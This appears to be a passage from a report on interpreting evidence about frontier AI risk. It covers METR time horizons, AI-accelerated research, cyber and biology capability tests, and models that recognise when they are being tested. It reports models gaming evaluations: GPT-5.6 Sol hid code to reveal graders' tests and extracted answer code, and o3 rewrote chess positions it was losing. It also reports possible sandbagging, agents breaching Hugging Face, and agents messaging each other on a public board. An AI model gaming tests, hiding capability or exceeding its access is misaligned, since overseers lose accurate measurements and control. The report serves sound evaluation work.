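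The doubling time is more secure than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. However, the post could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the slope.

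### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

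| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three results a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

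An assessor who finds only one of these figures in a news story should therefore check which scoring rule produced it. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with other models' time horizons.

### Extending the trend

If a model's horizon is H0 now and doubles every d days, its horizon after t days is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times 16 hours, which takes 3.4 doublings. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours takes 5.8 doublings. The number of days depends on which of METR's doubling times we use:

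| Doubling time | Period it describes | Days to one month at 50% | Days to one month at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 301 | 512 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 443 | 753 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 663 | 1,127 |

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. If progress continues from that date on the fastest trend, a model would complete half of month-long tasks around the start of 2027. On the slowest trend, it would do so around the start of 2028. For 80% reliability, the dates become the second half of 2027 and the spring of 2029. Even with the same formula and the same model, the choice of trend and reliability level can therefore change the forecast by more than two years.

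If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the formula's answer is off by one doubling time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, starting from 71 hours instead of 11.3 would make the projected date 236 days earlier, even on the fastest trend.

It also assumes that d stays constant. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. A company can't keep increasing that share forever. Growth could also speed up. If the first doubling took 89 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, a model would reach a horizon of one working month after about 266 days instead of 301. Measurement error could hide that difference. But by day 890, the horizon would be about eight working years on the steady trend and mathematically infinite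 on the accelerating one. Since a real horizon can't become infinite, some limit would have slowed the growth by then, but data up to a one-month horizon would be little help in predicting when.

Another assumption is that each doubling is equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and some of the early progress on METR's chart was easier to achieve than it appears. Outside this range, Fithian found that the relationship is close to linear, so uneven difficulty is less of a problem when extrapolating from today's horizons.

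Finally, the formula assumes that month-long tasks differ from shorter ones only in length. METR extended its tests in November, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best when a computer can check the answer, so benchmarks tend to cover the work that AI companies find easiest to improve. Real month-long projects, however, involve a good deal of deciding what to do.

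An assessor should also compare a new result with what she expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert thought the longest 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This gave an assessor who shared the experts' view good reason to expect faster progress, but one who already expected faster progress had much less reason to revise her forecast.

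### AI research done by AI

The doubling time would shorten if AI sped up its own development, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. People would then have less warning of catastrophic risks. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design their successors without human help.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up research by the same proportion, for instance if it mostly led the easier projects. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher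 a few days, with people still directing the work.

METR then studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October, using internal data and about 15 interviews. For comparison, its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) had ten working days of access to the model and used five tasks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimates collected by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, vary widely:

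| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

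METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. It treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and doesn't help with the rest, the faster part takes 4.6% of the original time and the rest still takes 45%, so the overall pace roughly doubles. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the pace would rise to only 2.2 times the original, and any further acceleration would have to come from the remaining 45% of the work.

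METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but METR changed its view several times during the study and is not confident in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial position.

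Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so it matters that METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. Its May 2026 review found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

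In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took METR's assessment as confirmation that time is short. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also pointed out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, so people who follow only those models may notice it late.

OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration than Anthropic's. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language report. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. Anthropic may really be accelerating more, or the two companies' indexes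 may not be comparable.

All these ratios are also hard to interpret because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but nobody knows whether ten points at the top of an index represent as much improvement as ten points lower down. "Twice the pace" means only that the index rose twice as fast. METR's estimate would overstate the acceleration if the index's points became easier to gain, and understate it if they became harder.

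### What happens in real research work

One way to avoid the problem is to look at how often AI completes the work researchers actually give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of infrastructure code.

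Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He says the gap between benchmark scores and actual ability is widening, and that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

We can test this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges. This gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 13 minutes in October. Naam is right about the level, since the October figure is about a seventh of the 16 hours METR had measured by May. But the implied doubling time is about five months, which is within the range of METR's trends. The 80% horizon hardly changes, from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's claim. This last result is fragile because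 neither success rate used in the fit is above 46%, so the curve has to extend well beyond them to reach 80%.

Some of the difference in level comes from how well the people used for comparison know the code. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

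Research also involves choosing what to work on. OpenAI staff said that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One staff member believed he was still better than AI at recognising promising ideas, but was not at all sure this would last. The evidence so far indicates that AI greatly speeds up well-defined work, but does not show that it could run the research alone.

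### Capability and power

General capability is only one of the links between an AI system and a catastrophe, and people disagree about how much it affects the others. Those who rate the risk high point out that limited capability has been one of the main reasons for thinking current systems safe. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR called capability a more important limit on catastrophic loss of control than alignment, at least for current models. Its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement. The argument that a model is safe because its capability is limited gets weaker each time the time horizon doubles. Eventually a developer has to show that its safeguards work or that its model has no harmful tendencies, which is much harder than showing that the model fails a test.

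Skills also carry over from one task to another. An agent that can navigate a large, unfamiliar codebase has much of what it needs to look for security flaws, so a rise in general capability can be a warning even if nobody has tested the dangerous skill itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A highly capable system has little power if it has no access to money, equipment or infrastructure, and people decide how much access to give it. They also expect AI to spread slowly, because organisations have to change how they work and because safety rules delay its use where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign them. On this view, society will have time to notice problems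 and adapt.

Mathematics illustrates the difference between ability and access. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof stands, it is evidence of extraordinary ability, but it does not give Claude access to a laboratory or a power grid.

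The argument about slow diffusion is strongest against scenarios in which society gradually hands its institutions to AI. It is weaker against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. It is also weak inside AI companies, where adoption is very fast. For each researcher, OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day, up from 0.5. A dangerous system would probably appear first in such a company, where it would have access to valuable computers and some of the world's most capable models.

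The breach of Hugging Face also counts against a sharp distinction between capability and power. Nobody had given OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's systems, and they used their skill to get it. But the breach ended within days and was far smaller than a catastrophe, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defences and institutions can contain a capable system. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI's ability to gain access will improve faster than people's ability to deny it. A general benchmark score measures at most the first of these abilities.

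## Interpreting tests of dangerous capabilities

General benchmark scores are poor predictors of specific dangerous capabilities. A model that writes excellent software may or may not be able to break into a well-defended network or help a novice in a biology laboratory. Developers, governments and research groups therefore test for these capabilities directly, and developers base many decisions about safeguards and release on the results.

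### From a threat model to a decision

OpenAI's handling of cyber risk from GPT-6 Astra illustrates the usual steps:

1. Describe the harm. In this threat model, someone names a target and the model carries out the attack with little or no human help.
2. Set a safety threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two for cyber attacks, High and Critical.
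3. Choose stand-in tasks. Testers can't attack a real power company, so they use simulated networks and software that they run themselves.
4. Draw out the model's best performance, which testers call elicitation. They switch off safeguards, provide suitable tools and let the model work for a long time.
5. Compare the results with the threshold and judge whether the model has reached it.
6. Decide on safeguards and release, and explain the decision in the model's system card.

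OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it said that Astra had reached it.

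OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough for release. When it tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked on Astra, so someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. However, OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which might stop a persistent attacker earlier.

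A mistake at any step can invalidate the conclusion. For example, if the developer leaves a harm out of step 1, nobody tests for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know it has that ability, but if it fails, it might lack the ability or the testers might not have drawn it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound.

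Testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have found the best combination of tools, instructions and extra training for a model. A later user might find a better one, so failing a test today doesn't establish that the model will keep failing. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

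In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model failed to complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its performance on AISI's simulated networks was also still rising when it reached AISI's limit on computing. In May, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so it would have been wrong to treat the April failure as an upper bound.

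A test can also miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Careful elicitation partly addresses the argument. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers only have to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. Testers have some advantages over attackers, since a developer can give them a version without safeguards or train it for the dangerous task. They can probably outperform amateurs but may not outperform a state, and they lose much of their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download.

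The answer works less well for loss of control, because a system acting on its own might use abilities that testers failed to draw out. Testers can train a model to display human skills, but they have no training examples for skills beyond those.

Barnett and Thiergart write that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test is to find the capability if it exists. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that the test gives no false positives. If a hurried test would find the capability 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers her estimate to 23%. If a thorough test would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers her estimate to about 4%. The model might still have the capability, but an estimate of 4% would justify a different decision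 than 23%. The 4% applies only to the tools available at the time, so she should raise it as better ones appear.

A success shows that a model is at least that capable, but only under the conditions of the test. A model that successfully attacks one kind of network might fail against another. The model might also have succeeded by taking a shortcut. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the model did before they count a success.

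Developers also use tests to predict what their next models will be able to do. They look for a less dangerous skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and hope the gap gives them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that both skills may arrive together. AISI's estimates illustrate how uncertain the timing is. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it cut this to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability. A developer that planned for a gap of two doublings would have expected 16 months of warning on the first estimate and about nine on the second. Two later models exceeded even the faster trend.

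### A randomised trial of help with biology

For biological misuse, the most relevant tests are uplift studies in real laboratories. These are rare, and earlier ones were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the largest public trial so far, randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet alone. The trial was preregistered, and independent judges assessed the outcomes.

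In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the full workflow, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few completions, the study can't show a moderate effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, a standard statistical test would not have distinguished the difference from chance.

The individual tasks give more data because many more people succeeded at them. When Hong and colleagues pooled these results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of the range, AI reduced the success rate by about a quarter. At the top, it more than doubled it. If we treat this as a 95% interval and assume that the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is:

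- about an 85% chance that AI helped at all
- about a 13% chance that it at least doubled the success rate
- less than a 1% chance that it tripled it

The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit per task for novices using those models, but poor evidence that AI gave no help, even though a headline based only on the 5.2% and 6.6% might suggest that. Modest gains could also matter more over a long project. If a project needed three such tasks to succeed and the gains were independent, a 1.4-fold improvement in each would make overall success 2.7 times as likely. The same calculation gives 0.4 times at the bottom of the range and 18 times at the top, so the trial is weak evidence about whole projects.

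o3 scored highly on virology questions, but in the trial, novices using models from about the same period showed no clear advantage in laboratory work. Sceptics can argue that this gap between test scores and practical help may persist in later models, even if it narrows.

Other evidence suggests that AI helps more than the trial indicated. In December 2025 the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. This could be consistent with the trial, because people can use AI to do something new to them that they could also have done with a search engine.

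Developers had already released stronger models when the trial appeared in February 2026, and by December the models it tested were about a year and a half old. Someone estimating the danger from current models can use the trial as a starting point, but should widen the range of their estimate and move it upwards. The size of these adjustments is guesswork until someone repeats the trial.

### Simulated network attacks

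Cyber tests are easier to repeat, because a tester can copy a simulated network and let a new model attack it the same week. AISI builds such networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and records whether a model gets from a starting point to a set goal by itself. Its results changed quickly during 2026:

| Result published | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
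| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| By May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network with a 32-step route that AISI planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

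GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest that a model's true success rate is above about 78%, since a lower rate would produce 12 in a row less than 5% of the time, but they don't prove that the model always succeeds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also used a median of 73 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). When AISI estimated the doubling time in February, it capped models at 2.5 million tokens, so a test with that cap might have missed the ability.

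AISI's cyber ranges differ from a defended company's network in several ways. Those built before Zero Energy had no defensive software and did not penalise models for triggering alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded to them. Its designers also turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. The range was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

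The models also had an easier start than AISI intended, because a configuration error gave them access to internal systems from the beginning, although they had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The results are a lower bound on what the models can do once inside a network, and much weaker evidence about whether they can get in. AISI's failed prediction is also a smaller error than it seems, because it was about a harder test. The comparison between models is less affected if, as seems likely, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed.

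Some of these differences make the test harder than real life. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the range's design, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

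Both of his statements can be true because an attacker can choose among many targets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting into a company's network, a 20% chance of escaping notice for long enough, and a 78% chance of completing the attack if it does both (the first two figures are invented). It would succeed against about 5% of companies. A particular company might find that tolerable. But an attacker who tried 100 such companies would have about a 99% chance of at least one success if the outcomes were independent. The 100 attempts would cost roughly $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. A company losing data is very far from a global catastrophe, so an assessor needs separate reasons to think that the same skill would work against many essential services at once.

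AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with Astra in December 2026. This caveat may not apply for long. AISI found in July that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, and users can remove the safeguards from those models.

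### Thresholds that a developer cannot rule out

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. This is an example of precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as if it had reached a threshold because the developer lacks good enough evidence that the model has not. OpenAI had done the same at the lower High level in February, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

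That wording can mean that the model came close to the threshold in good tests, that testing is unfinished, or that the model solved nearly every task, so the testers can't tell how much further its ability extends. In the spring, AISI's researchers described something like this last case, saying that the latest models were beginning to exceed the limits of their cyber tests.

The label also depends on how cautious the developer is. If a company adds safeguards whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a model has reached the threshold, its announcement shows only that its estimate is above 10%. If ten models received the label and their average chance of having the capability was 30%, about three would have it. A demonstration is much stronger evidence, because the model has done what the threshold describes. An assessor who records both precautionary labels and demonstrations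 as "threshold reached" may overcount dangerous models.

The evidence about Astra became stronger with *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for a model. Astra improved sharply on Sol, but the results leave real doubt about whether it has the first ability in OpenAI's definition, which covers many hardened, real-world systems.

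Zero Energy matches the second ability better. The Astra models received a single objective and developed new techniques to reach it on a hardened network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The support is incomplete because the test had no defenders and gave the models a favourable start. It also came three months after OpenAI had made its decision about GPT-6 Astra. Because OpenAI acted on weaker evidence in that case, the safeguards were in place before the better evidence existed.

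Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Its precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 involved a threshold much like CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

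An assessor should treat these findings separately. The statement about uplift is more alarming, but it is the developer's own judgement and concerns people who already have resources, so it doesn't establish that a novice could do the same. The judgement on CB-2 is that the model lacks an ability, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies fully. That judgement is also hard to test, because the only way to check whether a model's design for a new weapon would work is to make the weapon.

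### Models that recognise tests

A reassuring result is even weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, writes that such a model could sandbag, deliberately doing badly on a test of a dangerous ability, or behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of tests had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

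Researchers usually measure awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this for six OpenAI models. They compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations from anonymised records of real use. The figures are in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026):

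| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| How often models mentioned being in a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| How often models respected the warning | 10.2–37.4 percentage points less than in real use | |

The models behaved worse in the test than in real cases, whereas people usually fear the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen think the cause was what the models believed the test was for. When the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed their behaviour a lot. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, and the sample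 was small, with six models from one company.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern from an informal experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated on a very artificial task 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the work took a couple of days and the published comparison covers only this one task. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured.

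The number of times a model mentions a test is only a lower bound on how often it notices one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The tests may have become more realistic, the newer model may have noticed them less often, or it may have noticed as often but written it down less. OpenAI's general experience is a reason for caution, since the company wrote in December 2026 that each generation of models is better at detecting tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI said that stronger models more easily notice invented data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour.

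Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would deceive its operators in some situation. A test would catch a deceptive model 80% of the time if the model didn't recognise the test and 10% of the time if it did, and would wrongly flag an honest model 5% of the time. After a clean result, her estimate depends on how often a deceptive model would recognise the test:

| Chance that the model recognises the test | Estimate after a clean result |
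|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 17% |

At 80%, near the top of the range Hsu and Arnesen measured, the clean result has lost most of its value as evidence. She should still lower her estimate slightly, because the test would sometimes have caught the model.

A model's awareness that it is being tested mostly affects tests of propensity. A model can't solve Zero Energy just by knowing that it is a test, so a pass still demonstrates the ability as long as the model didn't cheat. A failure can be weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the model may have held back. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that a model could hold back on its own initiative or on a person's instructions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Extra training can sometimes recover a hidden skill, but only where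 people have examples of the skill to train on.

Sceptics can also fairly cite Hsu and Arnesen's result, since a model that misreads a contrived test can look more dangerous than it is. Alarming and reassuring results both need checking against behaviour outside the test. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that have a large computing budget to search for bad behaviour. A model is less likely to mistake real use for a test, but real use rarely includes an opportunity to do something catastrophic. The agents can create such opportunities, but only in artificial scenarios. Anthropic has tried to make test scenarios more realistic by building them from real internal records. The problem is pressing because OpenAI now requires each model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, and a model that recognised the evaluation could affect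 whether it passes.

### What a test report should contain

Readers can weigh a test only if the testers report how they ran it. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers adopt system cards unevenly, and that most standards for managing AI risks date from before general-purpose models and suit narrower systems. For a dangerous capability test, an assessor should look for:

- the threat model, and why the task is a good stand-in for it
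- the exact version of the model, the dates of the test and whether safeguards were on
- the tools, the computing budget and whether performance was still rising at the limit
- the number of attempts, including failed and abandoned ones
- how well people do on the same task, with and without AI
- how the testers checked for cheating, sandbagging and awareness of the test
- the result that would have counted as crossing the threshold, written down before the test

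AISI's account of Zero Energy does well on several of these points. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and published the run counts, costs and missing defences. It also disclosed the configuration error, which made its own test look worse. Hong and colleagues did well on the last point by fixing their method of analysis before they knew which participants had used AI. This matters because a developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can nearly always interpret them in a way that permits release.

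A report can be complete and still not support its conclusion. METR made this criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. The conclusion may still be true, but when a system card states that a risk is low without giving adequate reasons, an assessor should change her estimate of that risk only slightly.

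## Interpreting incidents and observed misbehaviour

Besides test results, assessors have evidence from things that models did without being asked. News reports tend to use the same words for four different situations: a model caused harm in the world, acted without authority but did little harm, did something unrequested inside a simulation, or misbehaved in a scenario that researchers wrote to provoke it. The table compares what each situation shows about the four links between an AI system and a catastrophe.

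| What happened | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the world | Enough to cause that harm | Strong evidence, if nobody directed the model | Existed | Failed |
| Unauthorised act with little harm | Enough for the steps completed | Equally strong evidence | Existed, at least in part | Something held, or nothing valuable was in reach |
| Unrequested act inside a simulation | Enough for the simulated task | Moderate evidence | Not tested | Mostly not tested |
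| Misbehaviour in a scenario written to provoke it | Enough to produce the behaviour | Weak evidence | Supplied by the researchers | Mostly not tested |

The amount of harm an incident causes is a poor guide to a model's propensity to misbehave, because harm also depends on the target. A model that tries to plant malicious code has the same propensity whether the code's reviewer is alert or careless.

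Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an unauthorised act that seems to have done little harm. Researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the board to communicate with one another during a web search task. The case is informative about propensity because these agents were looking for information, whereas most known incidents come from tests in which somebody had told a model to hack something.

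In one experiment, researchers had models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, without being asked to. This is good evidence that o3 will break the rules of a game it is losing, but a model might behave differently on a real company's computers than in a simulation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

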